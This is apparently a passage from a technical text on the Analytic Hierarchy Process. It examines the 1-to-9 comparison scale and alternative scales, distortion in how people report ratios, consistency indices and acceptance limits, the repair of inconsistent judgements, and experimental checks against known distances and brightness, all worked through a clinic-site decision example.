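Equal steps on the scale from 1 to 9 have unequal effects on the priorities. With two items, a judged ratio of *a* to 1 gives the first item a priority of *a*/(*a* + 1). Moving from 1 to 2 raises this priority from 0.50 to 0.67, while moving from 8 to 9 raises it only from 0.89 to 0.90. The scale is therefore coarse for items that are nearly equal, where a small error is most likely to change the winner. Saaty's finer steps from 1.1 to 1.9 fill this gap, but the usual list of phrases has nothing between "equally" (1) and "equally to moderately" (2).

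The scale's upper limit of 9 can also make someone with consistent views give inconsistent answers. Suppose the officer thinks cost is 3 times as important as access, and access 5 times as important as room to expand. Cost must then be 15 times as important as room to expand, but the officer can answer at most 9. With the row geometric mean method, the priorities for cost, access and room to expand are then 0.67, 0.27 and 0.06 instead of 0.71, 0.24 and 0.05.

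The error caused by the scale's upper limit is small, and Saaty's practice of comparing only fairly similar items makes it less common. Raising the limit would not remove it. If A is rated the maximum number of times better than B, and B the maximum number of times better than C, the implied ratio of A to C is above the maximum on any scale.

### Other numbers for the same words

Researchers have proposed many ways to convert the nine verbal grades into numbers. The table shows the usual scale and four others. The last column gives the score of site X if the committee treats the officer's six answers (3, 5 and 2 for the criteria; 1/2, 4 and 3 for the sites) as verbal grades and converts them with each scale:

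| Scale | Rule for grade x | Moderate (3) | Strong (5) | Very strong (7) | Extreme (9) | Score of X |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole numbers | x | 3 | 5 | 7 | 9 | 0.491 |
| Balanced | Equal steps in priority | 1.50 | 2.33 | 4 | 9 | 0.543 |
| Inverse linear | 9/(10 − x) | 1.29 | 1.80 | 3 | 9 | 0.535 |
| Geometric | 2 to the power x − 1 | 4 | 16 | 64 | 256 | 0.448 |
| Power | x squared | 9 | 25 | 49 | 81 | 0.301 |

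X wins on the balanced and inverse linear scales and loses on the other three, although the officer's words are the same on all five. The whole numbers give cost a weight of 0.65. The balanced scale reduces this to 0.48, so X's advantages on the other two criteria outweigh its higher price.

Salo and Hämäläinen designed the balanced scale to fix the uneven steps. They raise the larger of two items' priorities from 0.50 to 0.90 in steps of 0.05 and calculate the ratio at each step. "Strong" is the fifth grade, so it gives priorities of 0.70 and 0.30, a ratio of 2.33. The steps are even only when there are two items. A later variant, the balanced power scale, does something similar for three.

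On a geometric scale, each grade is the previous one multiplied by a fixed factor, so judgements can be chained by adding steps. "Moderate" is two steps above "equal" and "strong" is four, so a moderate preference followed by a strong one makes six steps, which is "very strong". On the whole-number scale the same chain gives 15. But a chain that passes "extreme" still has no matching grade, and there is no single agreed factor. Freerk Lootsma's factor of 2 makes "extreme" equal to 256, while Finan and Hurley's factor of about 1.12 makes it only 2.44.

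The power scale squares the usual whole numbers, which makes every preference look more extreme. Patrick Harker and Luis Vargas proposed it along with a square-root scale, which ends at 3, but conceded that the usual numbers would often work better than either.

### Which numbers fit best?

Cavallo and Ishizaka (2022), in *Evaluating scales for pairwise comparisons*, tested eight scales against known distances. They asked 66 architecture students in Naples which of two cities was farther from Naples, and to choose a phrase for how much farther. The form showed the distances on a map, so the students did not have to guess them. One set of cities was in the surrounding region of Campania, another in Italy as a whole and a third across Europe. After excluding 14 students who had ranked the cities wrongly or given circular answers, the researchers calculated the average factor by which each scale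 missed the true ratios. A perfect scale would score 1:

| Scale | Campania | Italy | Europe | Students it fitted best (of 52) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inverse linear | 1.20 | 1.41 | 1.80 | 28, 28, 37 |
| Square root | 1.24 | 1.40 | 2.07 | 15, 18, 4 |
| Balanced | 1.31 | 1.64 | 1.84 | 4, 1, 4 |
| Whole numbers | 2.14 | 2.77 | 2.27 | 0, 0, 0 |
| Geometric, factor 2 | 4.40 | 11.82 | 10.44 | 0, 0, 1 |
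| Power | 6.63 | 13.48 | 9.76 | 0, 0, 0 |

Saaty's whole numbers were not the best fit for any student in any of the three problems. However, the experiment favours scales with small numbers, because most of the true ratios were small. The largest was 2.1 in Campania and 3.5 in Italy, and six of the ten European ratios were below 2. The poor result for the geometric scale is also weak evidence about versions with a smaller factor. Still, the bar experiment supports the same conclusion, since its averages of 1.30, 2.02 and 3.65 all lie between the inverse linear and balanced values for the same phrases.

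Preferences have no true ratios to check against, so researchers use other tests. Vrolijk and Huizingh (*An Empirical Evaluation of the Scale Sensitivity in the AHP*, 1996) had 89 people choose among apartments. They found that four scales, including the whole numbers and the balanced scale, differed significantly in how well they predicted the participants' preferences. Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen (*Comparison of Different Versions of AHP in Assessing Criteria Weights*, 1996) found in an internet experiment that the balanced scale reduced both inconsistency and the variation in weights.

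However, lower inconsistency is only weak evidence in favour of a scale. If a scale turned every phrase into 1, everybody would be perfectly consistent, but the committee would learn nothing about their preferences. Scales with smaller numbers also make judgements look more consistent, though to a lesser degree. Vrolijk and Huizingh allowed for this by generating random matrices for each scale, 2.4 million in all, and measuring inconsistency relative to those.

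A simulation by Sáenz-Royo and Chiclana (2025), *Contribution of the ratio scale of expert judgments*, suggests that the choice of scale hardly matters. They model a judge who compares three alternatives of known value. The judge is most likely to pick the correct grade and less likely to pick one further away, and a single parameter sets the judge's expertise. They calculate the probability of each of the 5,832 possible matrices and the average value of the alternative that AHP would select. Of seven scales, the balanced one did best overall and the power scale usually did worst, but the gap between the best and worst results stayed below 8 per cent except for judges who knew almost nothing.

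This result offers limited reassurance because the simulated judge compares the alternatives only as wholes, with no criteria to weigh. In such comparisons, changing the scale will seldom change which alternative comes first if the judgements are consistent in order, so that nobody prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. The clinic is different because X and Y are each better on at least one criterion, and the scale affects how much a large advantage on one criterion counts against smaller ones on others. *Multi-Attribute Decision-Making*, a 2025 study of AHP and its multiplicative version, also treats the scale and the way of combining criteria as connected. It proposes a new scale parameter that lets the multiplicative version stand in for ordinary AHP.

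*A different perspective on a scale for pairwise comparisons* (2015) recommends reducing the scale to 1 to 3. It compares judgements of importance with judgements of pain, which people find harder to rate from 1 to 100 than from 1 to 3. The comparison is plausible, but the formal argument depends on a mathematical constant of about 3.33, and the paper calls for further study of whether this applies to subjective scales in general.

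### A scale for each person

If people disagree about what the words mean, the obvious remedy is to give everyone a personal conversion table. Ahmed and Kilic build one from the judgements a person has already made:

1. They convert the person's phrases with the usual whole numbers and compute priorities.
2. For each phrase, they find all the pairs for which the person used it and average the ratios of the computed priorities.
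3. They make this average the new value of the phrase and compute the priorities again.

In a worked example, a judge compares two pairs using the same phrase, which initially has a value of 2. The ratios of the computed priorities for those pairs are 1.62 and 1.35, so the phrase gets a new value of 1.49.

They tested this on 164 students who compared pictures of 10 to 90 dots, and on 154 who compared blackened bottles weighing 50 to 450 grams. Each student made 36 comparisons in words. The test also included an earlier method by Dong and colleagues, which looks for numbers that make a person's phrases fit together as consistently as possible. The table shows how well the computed priorities matched the true ones, with 1 for a perfect match and higher values for a worse one:

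| Conversion | Dots | Bottles |
|---|---|---|
| Whole numbers for everyone | 1.151 | 1.147 |
| Personal scale, Ahmed and Kilic | 1.163 | 1.148 |
| Personal scale, Dong and colleagues | 1.126 | 1.100 |

Dong and colleagues' method was significantly better than the fixed scale, but Ahmed and Kilic's was not, perhaps because it starts from priorities that already contain the errors of the whole-number scale. In their simulations, the fixed scale came closest to the true priorities for the larger matrices. But they had generated the simulated phrases with Saaty's scale, which gave it an advantage it would not have with real judges.

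### Why a regular distortion can stay hidden

Suppose the officer uses no words and may write down any positive number. The answers can still be wrong if the officer's sense of ratios is distorted. Defenders of AHP often appeal to the psychologist Stanley Stevens, who in the 1940s and 1950s developed ways of measuring sensations by having people put numbers to them. Stevens proposed that people report not the true ratio of two stimuli but a power of it:

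reported ratio = (true ratio)ᵏ

If k is 1/2, people report a ratio of 4 as 2 and a ratio of 9 as 3. The distortion is regular, because people still give equal answers when the true ratios are equal.

A power distortion also leaves consistent judgements consistent. The officer's first set of judgements had ratios of 2 (cost to access), 3 (access to room) and 6 (cost to room). These could be the square roots of 4, 9 and 36, which are just as consistent, because 4 × 9 = 36. They could equally be the squares of 1.41, 1.73 and 2.45. The table shows the weights in each case, and the score of X with the officer's site judgements left unchanged:

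| k | Ratios in the officer's mind | Cost | Access | Room to expand | Score of X |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 4, 9, 36 | 0.783 | 0.196 | 0.022 | 0.434 |
| 1 | 2, 3, 6 | 0.600 | 0.300 | 0.100 | 0.515 |
| 2 | 1.41, 1.73, 2.45 | 0.473 | 0.334 | 0.193 | 0.570 |

All three rows fit the officer's answers exactly, yet Y wins in the first row and X in the other two. A consistency check compares the answers only with one another, so it cannot distinguish between the rows.

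Powers are the only continuous distortions that a consistency check can never detect. Suppose a judge turns every true ratio r into an answer f(r). The answers are always consistent only if f(r × s) = f(r) × f(s) for all ratios r and s, and the only continuous functions that satisfy this are powers. Saaty was aware of this possibility early on, and his 1980 book discusses an "eigenvalue power law", which he thought relevant as an approximation when people sort items into clusters or levels.

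The same problem limits personal scales. If a set of numbers makes someone's phrases consistent, so do the numbers' squares and square roots. A method that aims for consistency must therefore take the overall size of the numbers from another source. Dong and colleagues use Saaty's scale as the reference in their example, and Zhou and colleagues keep every value within a certain distance of Saaty's number. Finan and Hurley instead ask the person what percentage "moderately" stands for, which at least adds new information.

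### Numerals and numbers

Psychologists have since found that even Stevens's law is too simple. Bernasconi, Choirat and Seri (2010), in *The Analytic Hierarchy Process and the Theory of Measurement*, draw on work by Louis Narens and Duncan Luce, who distinguish the numeral a person utters from the number it stands for. Someone who calls one tone "3 times" as loud as another has produced the numeral 3, but the loudness the person experiences may have a different ratio. Narens writes the relationship as

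W(p) = ψ(z)/ψ(x)

where z and x are the two stimuli and p is the person's answer. The function ψ gives the strength of each sensation, and W turns the answer into the ratio it really stands for. Mathematical psychologists call this a separable representation, because it separates the two places where distortion can enter.

For AHP, only W is a source of error. The officer's priorities are supposed to express how much cost and access matter to the officer, which ψ describes. If the officer values the second million dollars less than the first, AHP should record that preference. W causes an error when the officer values one thing 7 times as much as another but says 5.

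Narens showed how to test whether people's numerals behave like ordinary numbers. Suppose a listener makes a tone "twice as loud" and then makes the result "3 times as loud". If numerals behaved like numbers, the listener would reach the same loudness by making the original tone "6 times as loud". A weaker condition requires only that the order not matter, so that doubling and then tripling gives the same loudness as tripling and then doubling. Experiments on loudness by Ellermeier and Faulhammer in 2000 and by Zimmer in 2005 supported the weaker condition but not the stronger one.

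The stronger condition is the same as consistency in AHP. If it fails, people's judgements will be inconsistent even if they never make a careless mistake. Saaty's surplus judgements can average out random errors, but not an error that always goes in the same direction. If the weaker condition holds, someone who can work out the form of W can still recover true ratios.

### Distances from Milan

Bernasconi and colleagues tried to do this with 69 economics students at the University of Insubria in northern Italy. The students compared the distances of Turin, Venice, Rome, Naples and Palermo from Milan. For each of the ten pairs, they named the farther city and said how many times as far away it was, using a whole number from 1 to 9. They earned more money for more accurate estimates. The students used no verbal labels, and the true ratios all fit on the scale, since Palermo is about 7 times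 as far from Milan as Turin is.

For each student, the researchers estimated the distances the student seemed to have in mind together with the distortion in reporting them. They extended the logarithmic model behind the row geometric mean by one term:

log aᵢⱼ = d + βd³ + error, where d = log wᵢ − log wⱼ

If β is zero, this is the ordinary model, with only random errors. If β is negative, the student understates ratios, especially large ones.

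For 47 of the 69 students, the researchers could reject the hypothesis that the numerals were undistorted. Most students understated the ratios, especially large ones, and only four tended to overstate them. The distortion also affected the answers more than random error did. Removing the estimated random errors reduced the inconsistency only slightly, and it disappeared only when the researchers removed the distortion as well. The eigenvector and row geometric mean methods gave almost identical priorities, so switching between them would not have helped.

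A distortion of this kind causes some inconsistency, but often too little to attract attention. Suppose β = −0.05 and a judge with no random error has the ratios 3, 3 and 9 in mind. The judge reports about 2.8, 2.8 and 5.3. The first two answers imply that the third should be 7.9, but the consistency ratio is only about 0.02, far below Saaty's usual limit of 0.1. The largest priority comes out as 0.64 instead of 0.69, and the smallest as 0.11 instead of 0.08.

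The experiment has limits. Ten judgements per student are few for estimating five distances and a distortion, although an earlier experiment by the same researchers, in which people could give any number, had similar results. The 22 students who showed no clear distortion may still have had one, because the model detects distortion only through the inconsistency it causes and so cannot detect a pure power, which causes none. Distances are also easier to think of as ratios than the importance of access to a clinic is, so the results may be worse for real criteria, but this experiment cannot show whether they are.

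The conversion table makes verbal preferences too strong, but people who give numbers, like the students, tend to make large ratios too small. A committee in which some members answer in words and others in numbers could therefore record a disagreement that does not exist. Robert Dyer and Ernest Forman advise against mixing words and numbers within one set of judgements.

Bernasconi and colleagues suggest either correcting the answers with the estimated W or warning people that they tend to understate large ratios. They add that the distortions multiply in a hierarchy with several levels and may get worse. They examined the effect on groups in a later study. Correcting a committee's answers is difficult because each member may need a different correction. The members could practise on things with known sizes, such as areas or distances, but the bar experiment showed that the way a person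 uses words for one set of items may not carry over to another.

### Do people compare by ratios at all?

Narens's theory still assumes there is a ratio in the person's mind for W to recover. Veit (1991), in *Can people compare stimulus information by a ratio operation?*, reviews evidence that casts doubt on this. Researchers had asked people to judge both the ratios and the differences of the same stimuli, expecting them to follow both instructions. If two sounds produce sensations of 1 and 2, and two others produce sensations of 8 and 10, the first pair has the larger ratio (2 against 1.25) but the second has the larger difference (2 against 1). People who actually made both kinds of comparison would therefore sometimes rank the pairs in opposite orders on the two tasks.

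Veit reports that the ratio judgements were consistently a nearly exponential function of the difference judgements. People gave larger ratios to pairs they judged to differ more, which suggests that they made a single comparison and expressed it in two ways. Michael Birnbaum and Robert Elmasian had reached the same conclusion for loudness in 1977.

If people compare two criteria by judging the difference between them, an officer who says that cost is 3 times as important as access has judged how far apart the two are and then chosen a number that seems suitably large. The logarithm of that number would measure the gap, and the priorities would still rank the criteria correctly. But weights of 0.6 and 0.2 would not mean that cost matters 3 times as much as access, and the weighted sum is valid only if they do.

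## What does the consistency check show, and how consistent are people?

The consistency check is AHP's only built-in test of the judgements. It measures only how much a person's answers contradict each other, so a committee can run it without knowing the right answers. By convention, users accept a matrix if its consistency ratio (CR) is below 0.1, and ask the person to reconsider their judgements if it is higher.

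### From the eigenvalue to the ratio

The check starts from λmax, the largest eigenvalue of the comparison matrix, which equals the number of items n if the judgements are consistent and is larger if they are not. Saaty's consistency index (CI) is

CI = (λmax − n)/(n − 1)

The eigenvalues of a comparison matrix always add up to n. In a consistent matrix, one eigenvalue is n and the other n − 1 are zero. If the largest eigenvalue, λmax, is greater than n, the others must add up to n − λmax, which is negative. The consistency index is the average of these other eigenvalues with the sign reversed.

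For the finance officer's judgements of the three criteria (3, 5 and 2), λmax is 3.0037, so the index is 0.0018. Saaty showed that twice the index is approximately the variance of the relative errors, which are the proportional gaps between the judgements and the ratios of the computed priorities. The square root of twice 0.0018 is about 0.06, which matches the 6 per cent by which each of the officer's judgements differs from the ratio of the priorities.

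To decide how large an index is too large, Saaty compared it with the index of meaningless answers. For each size of matrix, he filled 50 matrices with random numbers from the nine-point scale and their reciprocals, and averaged their indices. This average is called the random index, and the consistency ratio is CI divided by it. Later tables, such as the one in Obata and Shiraishi (2026), in *Size Independence of Consistency Index for Pairwise Comparison Matrices*, give somewhat different values:

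| Items | Random index, 1977 | Random index, later |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.416 | 0.58 |
| 4 | 0.851 | 0.90 |
| 5 | 1.115 | 1.12 |
| 6 | 1.150 | 1.24 |
| 7 | 1.345 | 1.32 |
| 8 | 1.334 | 1.41 |
| 9 | 1.315 | 1.45 |
| 10 | 1.420 | 1.49 |

Fifty matrices were too few to give a stable average. The 1977 random index values decrease between seven and nine items, while the later values rise steadily. Using the later value for three items, the officer's consistency ratio (CR) is 0.0018/0.58, or about 0.003.

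The limit of 0.1 also goes back to the 1977 paper, where Saaty proposes accepting only low ratios and mentions 0.1 as an example, without deriving it. A second test in the paper signals possible inconsistency only when the index exceeds 2. That test is almost useless, since even random matrices have an average index of no more than about 1.5.

### A low ratio and a different winner

The officer judged cost to be 5 times as important as room to expand, although the other two answers imply 6. If the officer had said 4 instead, the CR would be 0.016, still far below the limit, but site X would win by 0.502 to 0.498. The table shows what happens with other answers to this question when everything else stays the same:

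| Cost against room to expand | CR | Score of X | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.117 | 0.535 | X |
| 3 | 0.046 | 0.515 | X |
| 4 | 0.016 | 0.502 | X |
| 5 | 0.003 | 0.491 | Y |
| 6 | 0 | 0.483 | Y |
| 9 | 0.016 | 0.467 | Y |

Every whole number from 3 to 9 passes the check, so the officer can pass with answers that favour either site. A pass therefore does not show that the judgements are precise enough to choose between two sites this close together.

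The limit also allows large errors in larger matrices. If every judgement contains an independent random error of the same average size, a CR of 0.1 corresponds to answers that are typically wrong by a factor of about 1.8. A true ratio of 3 might easily come out as 5.4 or 1.7. This factor is nearly the same for three items as for eight.

Saaty warned that more consistent answers are not necessarily closer to the truth, only more logically related and less like random numbers. In one of his experiments, people compared the brightness of four objects at different distances from a lamp. The first set of judgements had a CR of about 0.15, which is above the limit, but the computed priorities were all within 0.02 of the values that physics predicts.

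### Looking for the worst contradiction

The CR summarises the whole matrix, so one serious contradiction can disappear among many reasonable answers. Koczkodaj proposed an index in 1993 that looks for the worst case instead. Rutka and Smarzewski (2026), in *Inconsistency in the analytic hierarchy process under data uncertainties*, define it for three items i, j and k as

K = 1 − min(aᵢₖ/(aᵢⱼaⱼₖ), aᵢⱼaⱼₖ/aᵢₖ)

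To calculate K, one divides the smaller of the stated and implied judgements by the larger and subtracts the result from 1. For the officer, who said 5 where the other answers imply 6, K is 1 − 5/6, or 0.17. If the officer had said 4, K would be 0.33. K always lies between 0 and 1. With more than three items, one computes K for every group of three and takes the largest value. The group with that value contains the three judgements to review.

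A matrix from Ishizaka and Siraj (2020), in *Interactive consistency correction in the analytic hierarchy process to preserve ranks*, illustrates why this is useful. A person compares five alternatives with an acceptable CR of 0.07. They judge, among other things, that A is half as good as B, B and E are equally good, and A is 4 times as good as E. The first two judgements imply that A is half as good as E, so K is 1 − 0.5/4, or 0.875. The eigenvector method ranks A first with 0.341 and B second with 0.313, although the person judged B better than A. If E is removed, B comes first by 0.421 to 0.344.

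Bana e Costa and Vansnick argued in 2008 that a ranking which contradicts a stated judgement is unacceptable, and they blamed the eigenvector method. Ishizaka and Siraj reply that the inconsistent judgements are to blame. They are right about this matrix, because no ranking can put B above A and A above E while treating B and E as equal, and the row geometric mean method also ranks A first. Their reply would not work for a matrix where some ranking fits all the judgements but the method produces a different one.

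A low CR also does not guarantee that the ranking will stay the same when the numbers on the scale change. Calvo and Mazurek (2026) show this in *Ranking stability under uniform preference intensification in pairwise comparison matrices* with six features that NASA compared for a lunar space station, such as a galley and a room table. NASA entered 2 for every preference and 1 for every tie, which gives a CR of 0.08. If every 2 becomes a 6, the eigenvector method swaps the features in third and fourth place. In simulations, such swaps became more frequent with more items and also occurred in matrices with a CR below the limit.

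Researchers have proposed many other indices, often without reference to one another. *Axiomatic properties of inconsistency indices for pairwise comparisons* (Brunelli and Fedrizzi, 2013) therefore sets out five conditions that any index should meet. For example, the order in which the items are listed must not change the index's value, and raising all the judgements to a power greater than 1 must not make them look more consistent. The paper proves that four published indices each violate at least one condition.

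### How consistent are people?

Bozóki, Dezső and colleagues (2013), in *Analysis of pairwise comparison matrices*, ran the most detailed of the experiments on this question. In 2010, 227 students at Corvinus University in Budapest each completed two sets of comparisons. In one, they looked at an imaginary map and said how many times larger one country was than another. In the other, they said which of two summer houses they liked more, and by how much. Each student compared four, six or eight items, with one question on each page and no turning back. This produced 454 matrices. The table shows the averages:

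| | 4 items | 6 items | 8 items |
|---|---|---|---|
| CR, countries | 0.007 | 0.008 | 0.014 |
| CR, summer houses | 0.091 | 0.103 | 0.126 |
| Koczkodaj's index, countries | 0.29 | 0.45 | 0.56 |
| Koczkodaj's index, summer houses | 0.63 | 0.79 | 0.88 |

The students were about ten times as inconsistent about houses as about countries. Under the simple model of random errors described above, their judgements of the countries were typically wrong by about 17 to 25 per cent, and their judgements of the houses by a factor of about 1.7 to 1.9.

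The difference probably has more than one cause. The students could see the countries, but they had to work out how much they liked each house. They could also write any number for the countries, such as 1.3 for a country 30 per cent larger, but had to use Saaty's scale for the houses. Smaller numbers also produce a smaller CR. Squaring every judgement roughly quadruples a low CR, so if the countries differed less in size than the houses did in appeal, their CR would be lower for that reason alone. The experiment does not prove that preferences are ten times harder to judge than areas.

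Inconsistency rose by around 16 per cent with each additional item. The order of the questions made no difference to the final CR. Bozóki and colleagues also tracked each student's CR as the answers came in, and found that it rose almost in a straight line. With six items, the first five answers in a suitable order cannot contradict each other, and each later answer adds one more opportunity for a contradiction. We would therefore expect a steady rise if the students made errors at a constant rate, so the result gives no sign that they became careless towards the end.

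Some students contradicted themselves more openly by preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. This happened in 38 matrices, of which 34 were about houses and 30 had eight items. Such circles have more chances to occur in large matrices, since eight items form 56 groups of three and four items form only 4. Ten of the 38 matrices had a CR below 0.1, so a matrix can contain a circle of preferences and still pass the check.

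In another experiment, described in *On the Inconsistency of Pairwise Comparisons*, Mazurek and Perzina (2017) asked people who already knew AHP to compare between three and seven items, without telling them the purpose of the study. Only 3 per cent of the matrices were fully consistent, and 36 per cent had a CR above 0.1. The average CR did not change significantly with the number of items.

The two results may differ because of the participants, since people who know AHP know that their answers should fit together and may check a new answer against earlier ones. The largest matrices also differed in size, since eight items need 28 judgements and seven need 21. And a test that finds no significant effect may have missed a modest one, particularly when individuals vary as widely as they did in Budapest.

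Mazurek and Perzina's participants may have made errors of about the same size whatever the number of items. If the errors are independent, the CR should then stay nearly constant, and the rise in Budapest would mean that the students' individual judgements got somewhat worse in the larger sets. Mazurek and Perzina's own explanation is more complicated: they suggest that the surplus judgements in larger matrices correct the inconsistent ones. This is doubtful, because surplus judgements make the priorities more accurate but leave the contradictions in the matrix.

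Only 5 of the 454 matrices from Budapest were fully consistent. This is no cause for concern, since the nine-point scale itself makes full consistency rare, partly because it stops at 9. Obata and Shiraishi report that only 343 of the 24,137,569 possible four-item matrices on this scale are consistent. The 36 per cent of matrices above the limit matter more in practice, because they would have to go back for revision even though they came from people who know the method.

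The form of the answer may also affect consistency. In *Comparing inconsistency of Pairwise Comparison Matrices depending on entries*, Cavallo, Ishizaka and colleagues had 120 architecture students in Naples compare five universities on four criteria. One group of 30 answered with any positive ratio, one with a ratio from Saaty's scale, one with a difference, and one with a degree of preference between 0 and 1. Those who gave differences were the least consistent. This seems to count against the theory that people compare by differences, but the result depends on how differences are converted into ratios. Cavallo and colleagues use an exponential function, which turns a discrepancy of 1 point into a factor of 2.7 and a discrepancy of 10 points into a factor of about 22,000. Since the students could choose any numbers, those who answered in tens would look far less consistent than those who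 answered in ones, even if their opinions were the same.

### Is 0.1 the right limit?

Obata and Shiraishi say that the 0.1 limit had no theoretical basis, and they ask whether it means the same thing for a matrix of four items as for one of seven. To find out, they leave out each item in turn from a matrix of n items, which gives n smaller matrices with the same judgements about the remaining items. If an index measures consistency independently of size, its average over these smaller matrices should equal its value for the full matrix.

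An index proposed by Peláez and Lamata in 2003 has this property. It averages a score over all groups of three items. The score is the ratio of the implied judgement to the stated one, plus the reciprocal of that ratio, minus 2. For the officer, this gives 6/5 + 5/6 − 2, or 0.033. Each group appears in n − 3 of the n smaller matrices, so averaging the index over these matrices gives every group the same weight as before.

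Saaty's CR comes close to having the property for larger matrices, but does not have it exactly. Obata and Shiraishi generated 3,000 random matrices of each size from four to seven items. The CR of the full matrix differed noticeably from the average CR of the smaller ones when there were four items, but agreed fairly well when there were five or more. Dividing by the random index therefore seems to make a CR limit about equally strict for most sizes. People's judgements are much more consistent than random ones, so the result for four items may matter less in practice. Even a limit that is equally strict at every size could still be too strict or too lenient at all of them.

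Rutka and Smarzewski approach the question through chance. They calculate how likely random judgements are to pass a given limit on Koczkodaj's index. If someone fills a matrix of three items with random numbers between 0 and a, all equally likely, the probability that K is at most ε is

P = 3/(4aτ) − 3τ/(4a) + (τ/2a) ln(τ/a) + ln(aτ)/(2aτ)

where τ = 1 − ε, provided that aτ is greater than 1. With a = 9 and a limit of 1/3, this gives about 0.12, so roughly one in eight random matrices would pass. For seven items, they examine seven groups of three that share no judgements. All seven have to pass, so the probability falls to 0.12 to the power 7, which is less than one in a million.

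This conflicts with size independence. A limit that stays equally strict in Obata and Shiraishi's sense becomes far harder to pass by guessing as the matrix grows. A committee needs a stricter limit for small matrices if it wants to screen out careless members, but not if it wants to compare the quality of people's judgements.

Rutka and Smarzewski also propose adjusting the limit to the size of the group. They choose the highest limit at which fewer than one matrix would be expected to pass if all the members answered at random. For three items and the same random numbers, the limit is about 0.66 for a committee of three and 0.24 for a committee of twelve. The officer who answers 4, with a K of 0.33, would pass in the smaller committee and fail in the larger one, which is hard to justify to the officer because the answers are the same in both. The rule also guards against an unlikely case,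 and a committee whose members all guessed would have a more serious problem than where to set the limit.

Their model has two further limitations. Random numbers spread evenly between 0 and 9 are greater than 1 eight times out of nine, so they usually favour whichever item comes first on the list. The new version of the index examines only 7 of the 35 groups of three among seven items, which saves work but can miss a contradiction in the other 28.

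A committee should apply whatever limit it adopts to each member's own matrix, because opposite errors can cancel out when the members' judgements are merged. Matrices with missing judgements need their own limits, which are difficult to determine, according to *Refined thresholds for inconsistency* (2025).

### Should inconsistent judgements be repaired?

A computer can make any matrix perfectly consistent by replacing each judgement with the ratio of the computed priorities. The CR falls to zero, but the priorities do not change, so the decision is no better. Lower inconsistency is an improvement only if the new judgements are closer to what the person thinks.

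The officer's matrix shows how much can depend on the choice of repair. Changing any one of the three judgements is enough to make it consistent:

| Change | Cost | Access | Room to expand | Score of X |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost against room from 5 to 6 | 0.667 | 0.222 | 0.111 | 0.483 |
| Cost against access from 3 to 2.5 | 0.625 | 0.250 | 0.125 | 0.502 |
| Access against room from 2 to 1.67 | 0.652 | 0.217 | 0.130 | 0.489 |

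X ranks first after the second repair, and Y ranks first after the other two. All three matrices have a CR of zero, so the CR cannot be used to choose between them, and only the officer can say which judgement was wrong.

Linares tested the automatic repair of inconsistent judgements in 2009, in *Are inconsistent decisions better*. According to Ishizaka and Antoniades, 18 graduate students compared five compact cars, both overall and on their looks. An algorithm then removed the contradictions and produced a new ranking. In a questionnaire, most of the students said the new ranking did not represent their preferences better. The sample is too small to establish that the repair did harm, but the result does not support doing it.

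Saaty had recommended asking the person again. The usual procedure goes like this:

1. The software computes the priorities and the CR. If the CR is below 0.1, nothing more happens.
2. Otherwise, it finds the judgement that differs most from the ratio of the two priorities.
3. The person can change this judgement or keep it. If the person keeps it, the software moves on to the next most inconsistent one.
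4. After each change, the software computes everything again.

Step 2 doesn't help with three items, because all three judgements differ from the priorities by the same factor. In larger matrices it can identify a single outlier, such as a reciprocal entered the wrong way round.

Antoniades and Ishizaka (2014), in *Experimental Evaluation of the Effectiveness of an Interactive Inconsistency Correction*, compared this procedure with automatic repair. Their participants chose between five ways of travelling from Portsmouth to Gatwick airport, and judged how close five British cities were to Portsmouth. Each person then saw three rankings, based on the original answers, the automatic repair and the revised answers, and picked the best without knowing which was which. Among the first 31 participants, the original answers came closest to the true distances for 20, the revised answers for 9 and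 the automatic repair for 2. But 13 had not revised anything in the distance task, so their original and revised results were identical, and the count of 20 probably includes these ties.

Ishizaka and Antoniades report more informative results, covering all 62 participants. In the distance task, the average error of the priorities was about 0.047 for the original answers, 0.045 for the revised ones and 0.070 after automatic repair. Asking again therefore made almost no difference to accuracy, while automatic repair made it clearly worse. Of the 39 people who had revised their answers in the travel task, 13 preferred the revised ranking, 14 the automatic one and 12 the original, about what random choice would produce.

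Even in the distance task, which was purely factual, 34 of the 62 participants revised answers that had been above the limit for inconsistency. The scale may be partly responsible, because Edinburgh is about 21 times as far from Portsmouth as Southampton is, and Saaty's scale stops at 9. People who knew the distances well could not have given answers that were both accurate and consistent, and pressing them to be consistent would have made their answers less accurate.

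Ishizaka and Siraj add that people may change an answer merely because the software presses them to, and that the usual procedure never explains what the contradiction is. They propose checking answers as they come in. The first n − 1 independent judgements cannot contradict each other, so they need no check. The software checks each later judgement that earlier ones already imply, and suggests a correction if the answer is too far from the implied value. This catches slips early, but it gives the first answers more influence because later ones have to fit them. Bozóki and colleagues would allow a correction only with the person's approval, because it can replace the person's real preferences with ones that are merely more consistent.

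The clinic's committee could show the officer that the answers 3 and 2 imply 6, and ask whether 5 was a considered judgement or a rough one. If the officer would have been equally happy to say 4 or 6, the officer's answers do not favour either site. Asking this is more useful than trying to reduce the officer's CR from 0.003 to zero.

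## Do the results match known quantities and people's own preferences?

The finance officer's answers can agree with one another and still be wrong, so researchers need to check AHP's results against something outside the comparison matrix. For distances or the weights of objects, they can use a map or a pair of scales. No instrument can measure people's preferences for chocolates or jobs, so researchers look at what people choose, how they rank the same items without AHP, and what weights they give when asked in another way.

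### Distances, brightness, wealth and weight

Saaty published four tests against known quantities in 1977. In the first, the judges drew on their experience of air travel to compare how far six cities are from Philadelphia. The table shows each city's share of the total distance:

| City | Miles | True share | AHP estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokyo | 7,449 | 0.361 | 0.397 |
| Cairo | 5,729 | 0.278 | 0.263 |
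| London | 3,658 | 0.177 | 0.164 |
| San Francisco | 2,732 | 0.132 | 0.116 |
| Chicago | 660 | 0.032 | 0.033 |
| Montreal | 400 | 0.019 | 0.027 |

The estimates put the cities in the right order, and only Montreal's has a large percentage error, at about 40 per cent too high. The individual judgements behind them were much less accurate. The matrix puts Tokyo at 3 times Cairo's distance (the true ratio is 1.3) and 9 times Montreal's (the true ratio is 18.6). The first error makes Tokyo look too distant and the second too close, so they partly cancel, which is why Saaty wanted more judgements than the minimum needed.

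In the second test, two groups independently judged the brightness of four identical objects standing 9, 15, 21 and 28 yards from a lamp. By the inverse square law, an object twice as far from a lamp receives a quarter of the light, so the objects' shares should be 0.61, 0.22, 0.11 and 0.06. The first group's judgements gave 0.61, 0.24, 0.10 and 0.05, and the second group's gave 0.62, 0.22, 0.10 and 0.06.

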